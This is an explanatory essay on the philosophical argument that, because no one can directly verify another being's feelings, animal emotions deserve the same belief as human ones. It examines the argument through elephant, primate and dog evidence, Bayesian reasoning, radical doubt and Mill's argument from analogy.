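# Animal emotions as real mental states: the argument from shared uncertainty about other minds

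## The argument and its terms

The shared-uncertainty argument starts from the observation that nobody can directly check what another being feels, whether that being is a person, a dog or an elephant. Those who accept the argument conclude that people should treat animal emotions as just as real as human ones. Philosophers, primatologists and nature writers have used it, mostly against scientists who held that animal feelings had no place in research because no one could observe them. Whether animal emotions are real matters in practice because most people think they owe more to a creature that can suffer than to one that cannot.

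The death of an elephant in Kenya is a useful case for the argument. On the evening of 10 October 2003, Shivani Bhalla, who studied elephants in Samburu National Reserve, was watching a matriarch named Eleanor drag a swollen trunk along the ground. At 6:21 Eleanor fell. Two minutes later Grace, the matriarch of another family, approached quickly with her tail raised and fluid streaming from the glands at her temples. She touched Eleanor with her trunk and foot, then lifted her back onto her feet with her tusks. Eleanor stood for a few seconds and fell again. Grace kept calling, nudging and pushing her after the rest of her own family had left, and stayed for at least another hour as night fell. Eleanor died the next morning. In *Behavioural reactions of elephants towards a dying and deceased matriarch*, Douglas-Hamilton, Bhalla and colleagues (2006) reconstructed the week's events from dated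 photographs and GPS collars that logged positions every hour. Members of Eleanor's family and four others visited the body.

Douglas-Hamilton and his co-authors begin by calling it an unanswered question whether elephants in situations like Grace's feel compassion or suffer. They end by offering Eleanor's death as an example of how elephants and humans "may share emotions, such as compassion". Their careful record of where the elephants went and what they did rules out some explanations, such as that Grace stood by Eleanor because they were close companions. On an index of how often two animals appear together, running from 0 to 1, Grace and Eleanor scored 0.10, while Eleanor and the females of her own family scored between 0.62 and 0.89.

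Animals may handle their dead for reasons other than grief. *On the nature of grief* mentions curiosity, confusion and perceptual cues, and cites experiments in which baboons groomed any object with fur on it. It also discusses the anthropologist Barbara King's view that the capacity for close attachment determines which species can grieve, so that interest in a corpse from a mere acquaintance is weak evidence of grief. By that standard, Grace's return to the body two days later, when she stood about silently and did not look distressed, is weak evidence. This objection does not apply to her effort to lift a living animal, because compassion does not require long acquaintance. But that effort is also behaviour, and one can imagine an elephant that lifts any fallen elephant and feels nothing. Measuring Grace's stress hormones would have added some evidence of distress, and recording from her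 brain perhaps more, but neither would have shown the distress itself.

### The problem of other minds

The problem of other minds is the question of what justifies the belief that other beings, human or animal, have thoughts and feelings. It arises from an asymmetry in how people know about mental states. Someone with toothache knows about the pain without consulting any evidence, while the dentist has to go by what the patient says and does and by the state of the tooth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005), people often know directly that they are in some mental state but never know directly that somebody else is.

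Direct verification, in the sense of checking a feeling by having access to it oneself, is therefore possible only in one's own case. Better instruments would not change that. Even if telepathy let one person have another's experiences, those experiences would then belong to the telepath, who would still have to infer that anyone else was having them. The more recent *Other Minds* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the obstacle looks logical and not merely technical, quoting the philosopher A. J. Ayer's remark that "telepathy is no better than the telephone" in this respect. The obstacle is the same between identical twins as between a human and a bat. Even philosophers who think that one can see anger in a face do not suppose that the observer then has the anger.

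The philosopher Anita Avramides distinguishes thin from thick doubt about other minds. Thin, or ordinary, doubt is about what a particular being feels on a particular occasion, or whether it feels anything then. For example, someone may wonder whether a friend who says she is fine really is. People have such doubts in daily life and often settle them by asking again or waiting. Thick, or radical, doubt is about whether any being other than oneself has a mind at all. Descartes imagined an evil demon bent on deceiving him, and such a demon could have made everybody else an automaton that moves as people move but feels nothing. This doubt arises in philosophy, and no amount of asking would settle it. Doubt about a whole species, such as whether any crayfish feels anything, falls somewhere between the two. The doubter takes other people's minds for granted, but watching one crayfish for longer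 would do little to settle the question.

People may know about a feeling even if they cannot verify it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2005 entry states that people lack direct knowledge about one another, but that it would take a further argument to show that they lack knowledge, or even the best kind of it. Certainty, by contrast, is a degree of confidence, and people often have it about others without direct verification. A parent who sees a child shut a hand in a car door is certain that it hurts. Evidence is whatever makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and unlike direct verification, it comes in degrees.

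Evidence can also count against the hypothesis. In *Macaque mothers' responses to the deaths of their infants*, Johnson, Talyigás and Carter (2025) compared 11 rhesus macaques whose infants had died with matched females who had lost none. They looked for signs that bereaved people show, such as loss of appetite, lethargy, stress and social withdrawal. In the first two weeks the bereaved mothers rested less than the others, the opposite of what was predicted, and they showed no other sign of grief. The sample was small, and a macaque might grieve without showing these signs. Still, the study makes it less likely that these mothers go through a long, despairing grief of the human kind, and the researchers did not need to share a macaque's experience to learn this.

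### Emotion and feeling

People disagree about animal emotions partly because they use the word "emotion" differently. In *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, Kret, Massen and de Waal (2022) recall a symposium in Amsterdam two decades earlier on "Feelings and Emotions", where some speakers treated the two as aspects of the same thing and others distinguished them sharply. They follow the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who defines emotions as "bioregulatory reactions" that prepare an organism for adaptive behaviour, and feelings as the mental representations of the bodily changes during an emotion. In plainer terms, an emotion is a state of body and brain that prepares an animal to act on something good or bad for it, whether or not the animal feels that state. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion.

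Emotions in this sense produce changes that an observer can detect in the face, voice, heart rate and skin temperature, but feelings do not show in the same way. In *What Do We Really Know About Animals' Emotions?*, an extract from his book *Mama's Last Hug* (2019), Frans de Waal writes of humans, "We show our emotions, but we talk about our feelings." According to Kret and colleagues, most researchers today accept that animals have emotions, and the disagreement is mostly about feelings.

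This usage is far from universal. Researchers still dispute whether an emotion can be unconscious, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux prefers to speak of "survival circuits" in animals. In everyday English, an emotion that nobody feels sounds like a contradiction. David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs look for general properties of emotional states in creatures as remote from humans as the fruit fly, and they deliberately leave open whether the fly feels anything. A headline about emotions in flies would lead readers to think that flies have feelings, which Anderson and Adolphs did not set out to show.

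A person who calls an animal's emotion real, or authentic, may be making any of three claims. Take a dog whose owner comes home. The weakest claim is that the dog has an emotion. *Increase of tear volume in dogs after reunion with owners* (2022) offers measurable support for this, reporting that dogs produced more tears when they met their owner again, but not when they met another familiar person. Human tear volume also rises with emotional arousal. A stronger claim is that the dog feels its emotion, that there is something it is like for the dog to have its owner back. Tears alone do not establish this, since a body can be aroused without anyone feeling it. The strongest claim is that the dog's feeling is like the owner's own gladness.

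One can hold the weaker of these claims without holding the stronger. In *Beyond Words*, the ecologist Carl Safina (2015) records a conversation with Cynthia Moss, who has watched the elephants of Amboseli in Kenya for some four decades. She tells him that elephants experience joy, and adds, "It may not be human joy. But it is joy." She leaves open whether it resembles ours. At that point in the book, Safina is less sure. The elephants look happy to him, but he wants proof that they feel happy.

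### Why behaviourists left feelings out

Charles Darwin thought it obvious that animals feel pleasure and pain, and his protégé George Romanes collected anecdotes to support mental continuity between species. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who distrusted anecdotes, described the underlying inference in 1894 as a double step, from one's own mind to the minds of people who behave alike, and from people to animals that behave like people. The behaviourists abandoned this inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, John B. Watson and later B. F. Skinner rejected every attempt to explain animal behaviour by unobservable mental states, and American psychology largely became the science of behaviour alone. By the middle of the twentieth century, according to Emory University's *A Snapshot of Scientific Thought on Emotions in Animals* (2024), leading theorists disparaged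 the study of animal emotions because science could neither measure nor verify them, even if they existed. Someone could follow this rule of method and still believe that animals feel a great deal. But Safina (2016) complains in *Animals think and feel* that the rule became a taboo in practice. A student could write that an elephant had positioned herself between her calf and a hyena, but not that she had done so to protect the calf. Safina considers it good science not to assume that animals have feelings, but bad science to insist that they have none.

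The shared-uncertainty argument applies the behaviourists' premise to humans as well. If nobody can observe a feeling in an elephant, nobody can observe one in a colleague either, so a scientist who assumes that colleagues have feelings needs some other reason not to assume the same of elephants. David Hume wrote in 1739, in a passage that Kret and colleagues quote, that when people and beasts share a mental operation, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". Philosophers had worked on the problem of other minds since Thomas Reid and John Stuart Mill, and debated it most around the middle of the twentieth century, so their arguments were available when Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. The interviewer in Nautilus' *A Conversation with Animal Rights Pioneer Peter Singer* recalls that it was then scientifically very controversial to say that other animals had subjective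 experiences. A consistent behaviourist can accept the shared-uncertainty argument, having also excluded inner causes from explanations of human conduct, but it counts against a scientist who takes a patient's pain for granted and demands proof that a dog feels any.

### The argument in its defenders' words

*Empathy and animal ethics* quotes Singer, a moral philosopher, answering the challenge that nobody can know that animals feel pain. When his daughter falls and scrapes her knee, he cannot experience her pain, but he knows of it from her behaviour ("she cries, she tells me her knee hurts, she rubs the sore spot") and because he behaves somewhat similarly when he is in pain. "The basis of my belief that animals can feel pain is similar," he writes, although a dog cannot tell him that it hurts. *Empathy and animal ethics* reads the passage as turning the question about animals into the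 general problem of other minds, and as suggesting that no one can be seriously troubled by that problem.

*Animal Liberation* itself contains more than this. In the pages excerpted as Animal Rights Library's *Do Animals Feel Pain?* (1990), Singer says that we cannot directly experience the pain of a best friend or a stray dog. He then points out that mammals and birds, like people, writhe, moan and try to avoid the source of the pain, and that their pulse quickens and their pupils widen. The central features of their nervous systems already existed when the human line split from that of other mammals, so they were not built to imitate ours, as a robot's might be. If people do not doubt that other humans feel pain, he concludes, "we should not doubt that other animals do so too". The resemblances provide most of the support in this version, and the shared uncertainty only removes an objection.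 This version also concerns pain, which is a smaller thing to attribute to an animal than compassion or grief.

Safina extends the argument to thought and emotion in general. When a sketchy-looking stranger crosses the street towards us, he writes, we cannot know what the stranger is thinking: "we observe, we resonate, but ultimately we guess". The philosopher Alva Noë quotes this in WUSF's *Making A Case For The Minds Of Animals*. Though Noë rejects the picture of minds as hidden, he sums up Safina's position fairly enough: people, scientists included, have the same kind of access to the minds of elephants as to those of other people. The example is odd, because our doubt about the stranger is ordinary doubt. We wonder what he intends but assume that he intends something, whereas a sceptic about elephants asks whether they feel anything at all.

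Safina also goes beyond guessing. In his summary of the book, he writes that when animals act joyfully in joyful circumstances, joy is "the simplest interpretation of the evidence". He says he knows that his dog has thought and felt when she rolls over to have her belly rubbed. He is more careful about how closely animals' feelings resemble his own. He grants that elephants and birds do not feel love as he does, but adds that neither do his wife, his mother or his next-door neighbours.

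The philosopher Kristin Andrews, in *Animal Emotions*, is the most confident of the group. She is no longer sure that the cat she rescued as a teenager understood when she was sad, since it may just have wanted a warm place to lie. But she does not doubt that the cat felt emotions of its own, and is "as certain as I am that anyone reading this feels their emotions". She reasons from the problem of other minds, which she takes seriously. On her account, a smile, a relaxed body and a report of being in a good mood are all symptoms of an experience, not the experience itself. She notes that having a human body has not always been enough to convince people that someone has feelings, since American doctors regularly operated on infants without anaesthesia until the 1980s, even for open-heart surgery.

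Andrews made the case at more length with de Waal in an article for *Science*. *The question of animal emotions* (De Waal and Andrews, 2022) discusses felt experience beyond mammals, including in octopuses and lobsters. But Andrews writes that evidence of animal feelings does not show what those feelings are like, and that an octopus's emotions probably differ from a person's much as their ways of moving differ.

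Kret and her co-authors are more guarded. Alluding to Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay, they say that no one will ever know what it is like to be a bat, "but neither will we know exactly what it is like to be our neighbor". The word "exactly" limits the comparison to the quality of experience, since nobody who says this about a neighbour doubts that the neighbour has experiences. They grant that anim
feelings remain inaccessible to science, but add that this is largely true of human feelings too. They argue that "the invisibility of animal feelings is not a good argument against them", since astronomers explain the movements of the planets by gravity, which is also invisible. They call it unreasonable to exclude feelings in all animals, especially those closest to humans, but remain agnostic about distant relatives such as invertebrates.

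The same premise supports demands of different strength. Kret and colleagues mostly ask that claims about animal and human feelings be held to the same standards of evidence. A person could accept this and still find the evidence for feelings in fish much weaker than the evidence for feelings in people. Andrews, and Singer on pain, go further and argue for the same verdict, that animal and human feelings deserve the same degree of belief. Safina moves between the two positions, since he describes guessing what strangers feel but knowing what his dog feels.

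De Waal co-wrote both the paper with Kret and the one with Andrews, but he stopped short of the verdict when he wrote alone. "Anyone who claims to know what animals feel doesn't have science on their side," he says in *Mama's Last Hug*. The title refers to the embrace that a dying chimpanzee called Mama gave the biologist Jan van Hooff, whom she had known for four decades, and de Waal declines to include her feelings in his description of it. He favours assuming that related species have related feelings, but calls this a leap of faith. He is hardly more trusting of what people say they feel, since someone may claim to have forgiven an insult and then bring it up again at the first opportunity. Still, he found it hard to follow his own rule. Barbara King, who reviewed the book in Michigan Public's *'Mama's Last Hug' Makes Case That Humans Are Not Alone*, noticed that he had written of Mama,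 "She was happy to see him," though King herself saw nothing wrong with the sentence.

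## From equal uncertainty to equal reality

De Waal wrote that the dying Mama was happy to see Jan van Hooff. He could not check this directly, but he could not have directly checked whether van Hooff was glad either. Whether this puts the two claims on an equal footing depends on a step that defenders of the shared-uncertainty argument seldom spell out.

1. Nobody can directly verify what any other being feels.
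2. So claims about animals' feelings and claims about other people's feelings are equally unverified.
3. People are right to believe firmly that other people have feelings.
4. If two claims are equally unverified, they deserve the same degree of belief.
5. So people should believe just as firmly that animals have feelings.

Defenders usually word the conclusion as a claim that animal emotions are as real as human ones, but reality does not come in degrees. A dog either feels fear during a thunderstorm or does not, and even slight fear is entirely real. An observer's confidence that the dog feels anything can be greater or smaller, so the conclusion has to be about belief. It also has to be about feelings, since an observer can measure other parts of an emotion, such as a racing heart, without this argument.

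Writers usually omit premise 4. A PBS essay by someone who has studied animals for more than thirty years comes close to relying on it. The author concedes that nobody can know what some magpies beside a dead companion thought or felt, but sees "no reason not to believe" that they were saying farewell. Having no reason to disbelieve something is not a reason to believe it, so the birds' behavior has to provide one. Singer's argument in *Animal Liberation* doesn't need premise 4, because it rests mostly on the resemblances he lists.

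### Equal access, unequal evidence

The word "unverified" can mean two things here, and neither meaning makes both premise 2 and premise 4 true. If it means that nobody else has access to the feeling, premise 2 is true, but premise 4 is false because people can have far better evidence for one thing they cannot check than for another. If it means that nobody has any evidence at all, premise 4 looks more reasonable, but premise 2 is false because people have plenty of evidence about one another.

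Claims about the past show the same thing. Nobody alive today saw what happened on the morning of 15 March 44 BC. Historians are still sure that senators stabbed Julius Caesar that day, but they have no idea whether he had eaten figs beforehand.

For feelings, the largest difference in evidence comes from speech. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2016) says in *Animal sentience* that, among humans, language solves the problem of other minds except when people cannot speak, as in infancy or coma. That may be too strong, since people lie, but a friend who says she is sad gives her listener evidence that no oyster can give.

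Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put this more exactly. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Prior odds are the odds before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

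Suppose, using invented figures, that an owner comes home during a thunderstorm and thinks her dog is as likely to be afraid as not, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. She finds the dog trembling in the bath. If frightened dogs do this 19 times as often as dogs that are only cold or bored, the posterior odds of fear are 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95.

That is the probability that the dog has the emotion. Trembling, like dogs' tears at a reunion, is much weaker evidence that the dog feels it. Because no one can feel an emotion without having it, the probability that the dog feels fear is the probability that it has fear multiplied by the probability that it feels fear if it has it. If both figures are 0.95, the product is about 0.9. The table compares this case with three others, again using invented figures.

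| Case | Has the emotion | Feels it, if so | Feels the emotion | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief in a friend whose brother has died | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 999 to 1 |
| Fear in a dog trembling in a storm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 9 to 1 |
| Grief in an actor weeping on stage | 0.2 | 0.9995 | 0.2 | 1 to 4 |
| Fear in an oyster shutting its shell | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 to 19 |

Nobody can directly verify any of the four claims, but some are far more likely to be true than others. The odds that the friend feels grief are 111 times the odds that the dog feels fear, and almost 19,000 times the odds for the oyster. The odds for the actor are lower than for the dog because weeping on stage is poor evidence of grief, though nobody doubts that actors have feelings. The doubt about the oyster is mostly about whether it feels anything at all, even if its body is in some defensive state, because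 it has only a few clusters of nerve cells and no brain like ours.

The lack of direct verification does not change any of these figures. An observer cannot share the oyster's fear whether or not the oyster feels any. Because this inability is equally likely in both cases, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. It does rule out one way of becoming certain, and ordinary evidence cannot produce certainty either, since a probability of exactly 1 would mean infinite odds. But probabilities as different as 0.05 and 0.999 both fall short of certainty.

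In *New evidence of animal consciousness*, Griffin and Speck (2004) argue that no single finding about animals' communication or problem solving proves that an animal is conscious, but that together the findings make it significantly more likely that some animals have simple thoughts and feelings. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, two independent signs with likelihood ratios of 3 and 4 multiply the odds by 12. Signs are often not independent, though. A dog may tremble and hide because of the same illness, so an owner who counted the two signs separately would become too confident.

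The rule applies to evidence both for and against an emotion. The missing signs of grief in the bereaved macaque mothers could count against grief only because finding those signs would have counted for it. A critic who accepts the negative result as science cannot dismiss a positive one in advance because no one can see a feeling.

Nobody has real figures to put into the table. The philosopher Adam Shriver (2020), in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, points out that such probabilities are subjective estimates. If a study found that termites have nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to damage, people should presumably think it more likely that termites feel, but he believes we can say how much more likely only in the vaguest terms. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't justify giving oysters and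 friends the same probability of feeling.

### Radical doubt cannot rank minds

Avramides's distinction between radical and ordinary doubt helps explain why premise 4 seems plausible. Premise 1 is strongest under radical doubt, such as the sceptic's evil demon scenario, where we can be no more certain of a friend's mind than of a dog's. But the conclusion is about ordinary beliefs about dogs and people, and the premises leave out most of the evidence relevant to those beliefs.

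The demon hypothesis is designed to fit everything anyone could observe. If a demon moved a friend exactly as grief would, she would shed the same tears and say the same words. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore 1, and no amount of watching her will change the odds. The same is true of the dog and the oyster. Because radical doubt applies equally to all other minds, it gives no reason to rank the friend above the oyster or to rank them equal. Ordinary doubt does vary with the evidence, falling when the friend explains what is wrong and rising when an observer learns that she is rehearsing a play.

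People therefore need something other than observation to deal with the demon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on other minds, the philosopher Robert Pargetter dismisses as implausible the hypothesis that God controls other people like puppets. By contrast, externalist philosophers such as Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske hold that people can know things without having an answer to the radical sceptic.

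The encyclopedia also raises the question of whether answering radical doubt would help with ordinary doubt, which past philosophers hardly discussed. It would help very little, because someone who proved that there was no demon would still not know whether his friend was sad today or whether oysters ever feel anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animal consciousness notes that psychologists generally ignore the problem of other minds "to good effect", but they still have to deal with the further difficulty that an animal will not answer questions about its experience.

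Someone may hold that people have feelings but dogs are automata that behave exactly as if they had them. Like radical doubt about other minds, this view fits everything a dog does, so the dog's behavior cannot refute it. But it exempts people from the doubt, and anyone who holds it needs a reason for drawing the line there. In the philosopher Jonathan Birch's *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (2025), a conversation among three invented characters, the moderate one, Moderus, calls such a line a "weird gulf". He sees no more reason to put one between himself and a dog chasing a ball than between himself and a child laughing at a toy.

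We may have more reason to doubt the feelings of some animals than those of other people. Shriver accepts that we can hardly doubt that cats and dogs feel while taking other people's feelings for granted. But he thinks some animals are so different from us that we can't ignore the difference, such as those that have nothing resembling a brain and don't react to harm as we would expect.

### Selective scepticism

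Without premise 4, the argument no longer shows that we should believe in animal feelings as much as human ones. It still works against a critic who demands certainty about animals but not about people. Such a critic may insist that we shouldn't believe a howling dog is in pain until we have ruled out every other explanation. Nobody has met that demand for any human, because the demon is always another possible explanation. The critic must either drop the demand or apply it to people too.

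In *Animal Mind*, the philosopher Bernard Rollin (2007) makes a similar charge, which could be called selective scepticism, against much of twentieth-century science. He argues that scientists came to disapprove of studying animal minds because they wanted psychology to resemble physics, not because they had disproved that such minds exist. In 1982 he replied to a noted pain researcher who had told a conference that the electrical and chemical activity in a dog's cortex differed from a human's, and that the dog therefore "did not really feel pain as humans did". The researcher confirmed, when Rollin asked, that he did his research on dogs and applied the results to people, and Rollin told him that either his speech or his life's work was therefore false.

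This is a good retort, but the researcher could have answered it in two ways. He could have said he meant only that a dog's pain is unlike a human's, which could be true even if the pain is dreadful for the dog. Or he could have said that he used dogs to study how nerves carry signals, and that a drug that blocks those signals in a dog may also block them in a patient, whether or not the dog feels anything. The second answer would not help a scientist who used a drop in the dogs' whimpering to measure how well a drug relieved suffering.

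Selective doubt affected how people treated animals. Around 1980 Rollin asked half a dozen eminent laboratory-animal veterinarians which painkiller they would give a rat in an experiment that crushed its limb. They answered that they could hardly know, since they were not even sure that animals felt pain. In a later commentary, *Animal Ethics and Animal Consciousness*, Rollin (2017) recalls that the veterinary students he first taught learned surgery by operating on the same unwanted dog nine times in three weeks, without pain control. These are his own recollections, and he was campaigning for a law on the subject, but the literature of the time partly supports him. When Congress wanted evidence that the law was needed, a search for work on pain relief in animals found two papers, one of which said that such work was needed.

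In *Animal Emotions: Exploring Passionate Natures*, the ethologist Marc Bekoff (2000) points out that much of what biologists accept about the evolution of behaviour depends on events in the distant past, which, like animal emotions, nobody can check directly. Excluding animal emotions from science for that reason would also exclude a good deal of evolutionary biology. One could object that an observer might in principle have been present when an extinct animal courted its mate, whereas no observer could ever have had its feelings. The philosophers Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson, cited in the Stanford entry on other minds, acknowledge this kind of difference between the past and other minds but doubt that it matters. They add that if nobody can verify a claim about another mind, nobody can refute it either.

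Bekoff's comparison is more useful for defending research than for defending premise 4. Biologists are more confident in some claims about the past than in others. Fossils and DNA both indicate that whales descend from land mammals, and almost no one in the field doubts it. An explanation of why some extinct bird sang as it did may be little more than a guess.

The critic may also conclude that an animal's emotion does not exist because nobody can verify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* discusses this mistake in connection with Donald Davidson, a philosopher who argued that we cannot say exactly what a dog believes because it lacks speech. John Searle and Colin McGinn took him to infer that dogs have no beliefs, and objected that failing to prove something exists does not prove that it doesn't. Davidson denied relying on that inference. The objection is still sound,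 and it applies to feelings as much as to beliefs.

Defenders can make the opposite mistake by accepting every report of animal feeling because none can be refuted. Rollin notes that Descartes rejected the senses wholesale because any one perception might be false, and that the same reasoning would let one accept all perceptions because any one of them might be true. He credits the idea to the philosopher Arthur Danto and regards both inferences as fallacies. Someone who dismisses every report of animal feeling because each could be wrong repeats Descartes's mistake.

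### Same standards and same verdict

The rebuttal of the selective sceptic supports applying the same standards to human and animal minds, but not reaching the same verdict on both. A court applies one standard of proof to every defendant, and convicts some and acquits others. The fact that it witnessed none of the alleged crimes would not justify convicting everyone.

By the same standards, any kind of evidence that counts for feelings in people also counts for feelings in animals, unless there is a reason to give it less weight. Moderus, in Birch's dialogue, reasons this way. He believes that other people are conscious because this explains their behaviour far better than the alternatives do, and he calls it "an unjustified double standard" to reject this kind of inference for consciousness while accepting it elsewhere in science. He then applies it to a small child who cannot yet talk,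 and to a dog. He admits that the dog provides no linguistic evidence, but neither does the child, and speech was never the only evidence for adults.

A person who follows this rule may well end up almost as sure about the dog as about the child, but only if the evidence for the two is about equally strong, and for other pairs it may not be. In *The other-minds problem in other species*, a lecture given two years after his article, Harnad (2018) said that people know their family animals are not zombies as surely as they know it of their own babies. He reported that doubt had largely gone for mammals and birds, but that "we are still not sure" about fish and invertebrates. He was describing the debate more than his own view, since he thought it patently obvious that a fish struggling on a hook suffers. Even so, Harnad, who cares a great deal about animals, did not claim that the evidence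 was equally strong for all of them. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro, in *Consciousness*, likewise calls it reasonable to believe that most animals have conscious states, while granting that some cases are much harder than others.

Shriver uses a hypothetical fire to show why it matters whether we give all animals the same probability of sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Firefighters at a burning research building have time to save ten cows, fifteen chickens, fifty fish or seventy ants. Shriver supposes, for the sake of the example, that the probability of sentience is 95 per cent for cows, 80 for chickens, 60 for fish and 10 for ants. Multiplying each probability by the number of animals gives an expected 9.5 sentient cows, 12 chickens, 30 fish or 7 ants. If the firefighters want to save as many sentient animals as possible, they should save the fish. But if they gave all four kinds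 of animal the same probability, whether high or low, they should save the ants, because there are more of them. Shriver calls the set-up highly artificial, and it ignores the possibility that a cow feels more than an ant.

### Doubting people as well

Premises 1 and 2 put animals and other people on an equal footing, but they do not establish how strong our grounds are for believing that either have feelings. Premise 3 does that. A critic who rejects it can keep premise 4 and run the argument backwards, still treating the two cases equally but concluding that because nobody has good grounds for believing in the feelings of animals, nobody has good grounds for believing in the feelings of other people.

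The behaviourist John B. Watson came near to this position. As Rollin reads him, Watson had to deny that consciousness existed in people as well as in animals, or at least that anyone could know about it. Rollin calls him "his own version of a consistent Darwinian" for this.

The animal advocacy group Animal Ethics argues in *The idea that only humans are sentient* that sceptics who doubt animal sentience because other minds are inaccessible would also have to give up their assumption that other humans are conscious, which makes their position implausible. This reply works against the many critics who hold that assumption. It won't persuade those who have already given it up, though they are rare outside philosophy.

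Bayes' rule gives a better answer. The critic wants to lower the figure for the grieving friend from 0.999 because nobody can share her grief. But this would be true whether or not she was grieving, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot lower her figure, just as it could not raise the oyster's. To have reason to doubt her grief, the critic needs evidence about her, such as signs that she is pretending.

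In practice, too, people have restored the symmetry by extending doubt about animal minds to some humans, with bad results. Rollin writes that the International Association for the Study of Pain long defined pain in a way that required language. This excluded animals, and also the babies on whom surgeons operated without anaesthesia. In a sense, the doctors who followed the definition treated babies and animals alike, but this consistency did not correct the definition's mistake, which was to give too much weight to language as evidence of pain.

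A more careful sceptic limits the doubt to science. Skepticus, the doubter in Birch's dialogue, doesn't mind what people believe about their pets, and he accepts that in daily life someone who sees footprints in the snow may infer a walker without further evidence. But he wants scientists to follow the astronomer John Herschel's rule that they may invoke a cause only if there is independent evidence that it exists and can produce the effect. Darwin followed this rule when he used the breeding of domestic animals to show what selection could do before using it to explain the origin of species. Skepticus argues that conscious states fail the test because some philosophers deny that they exist and others deny that they affect behaviour. He applies the rule to people too, and wants researchers to explain why patients say they are in pain without assuming that the reports are accurate.

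Moderus replies that each person has the independent evidence in his or her own case. He is sure that he went back to the Musée d'Orsay because he had enjoyed it the year before. Skepticus does not accept such evidence, since he thinks psychology began to make progress only when it stopped relying on introspection. Birch sides with Moderus but considers Skepticus's position respectable. That position concerns what may enter a scientific explanation, and a scientist could adopt it and still be just as sure that a colleague with a broken leg is in pain. It therefore does not support the conclusion that animals feel nothing, and Skepticus does not draw that conclusion.

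### Plants and thermostats

Premise 1 applies to any other being. Nobody can directly verify that an oak feels nothing when someone saws through it, or that a thermostat feels no relief when the room warms up. If equally unverified claims deserved the same degree of belief, people would have to believe in the oak's pain as firmly as in a neighbour's. Nearly everyone regards this as absurd, which is a good reason to reject premise 4 even without arithmetic.

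A defender who confines the argument to animals must explain why animals qualify and oaks do not. Membership in the animal kingdom is a poor explanation, because sponges are animals and have no nerve cells. The defender could answer that most animals have nervous systems and act in ways that suggest feeling, but this evidence varies from one animal to the next, and relying on it makes premise 4 unnecessary.

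Another response is to accept the result. Panpsychists hold that all matter is conscious, thermostats included. Shriver thinks this hardly helps anyone decide how to treat animals. Some conscious experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so even someone who knew that a hydrogen molecule was conscious would have no idea whether anything was good or bad for it. Instead of asking which beings are conscious, we would have to ask which ones have experiences that matter, and that question is no easier to answer.

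Most defenders would rather draw distinctions, and Gennaro offers a way to do so. He lists four kinds of evidence for consciousness: behaviour other than speech, language or other communication, the ability to learn and solve problems, and a brain like a human one. The more of these a creature shows, and the more fully it shows them, the more likely it is to be conscious. Rocks show none, and neither do plants. A tree, for example, does not jump away or scream when a chainsaw approaches. Apes do well on all or most of the four, and insects do less well. None of the four is strictly necessary. A paralysed patient, for example, may be conscious but unable to move or speak.

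None of them is sufficient either, and machines are the usual counterexample. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Searle, mentions toy dogs, computers and even radios, which do some of the things people do when they have vivid ideas in mind. Few people conclude that a radio has ideas. Gennaro suspects that people hesitate over robots partly because robots share no biological history with us.

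The fact that a thermostat's wiring fully explains what it does is not enough to show that it feels nothing. Harnad expects that science will one day explain everything people do in the same way, including what they say about their feelings, and that the explanation will seem to leave feelings no causal role. If he is right, a complete account of the friend's nerves and muscles would explain her tears without mentioning grief, but no one would conclude that she felt none. Each of us knows only our own feelings at first hand. The friend differs from the thermostat in that she is built and behaves much like us, while a dog is less like us and an oyster hardly like us at all.

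## Extending one's own case to animals

In 1865 John Stuart Mill asked what evidence he had that "the walking and speaking figures which I see and hear" have minds. His answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on other minds, became the standard version of the argument from analogy. Mill reasoned that other people have bodies like his and behave as he does, and that he knows from his own case that his feelings depend on his body and cause such behaviour.

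Mill reasoned that when he burns his hand, the change in his body causes pain, and the pain makes him cry out. When someone else burns a hand, he can observe the burn and the cry but not the pain. In his own case the burn leads to the cry only through the pain, so he concludes that the same is true of the other person. He compared this to Newton's reasoning about gravity. Newton had to show only that the force that pulls down an apple was enough to hold the planets in their orbits, not that no other force could do so.

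A dog that steps on a hot coal is also burned and cries out, and Singer's argument about animal pain extends Mill's. But people have also used analogy to argue against animal consciousness. In a chapter on the subject, the philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson cites a 1646 letter in which Descartes remarks that animals match or surpass us only in what we do without thinking, such as walking or eating. If an animal's actions resemble our absent-minded ones, analogy suggests that the animal is absent-minded all the time. The conclusion depends on which human actions we compare with the animal's.

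### A sample of one

The usual objection to Mill is that he generalises from one case to billions. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds* (2009), quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who compares this to coming across a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make noises. A. J. Ayer replied that each of us has observed the link between feeling and behaviour thousands of times, in many situations. This doesn't help much, because all the observations come from the same person and so add little evidence that the link holds in others.

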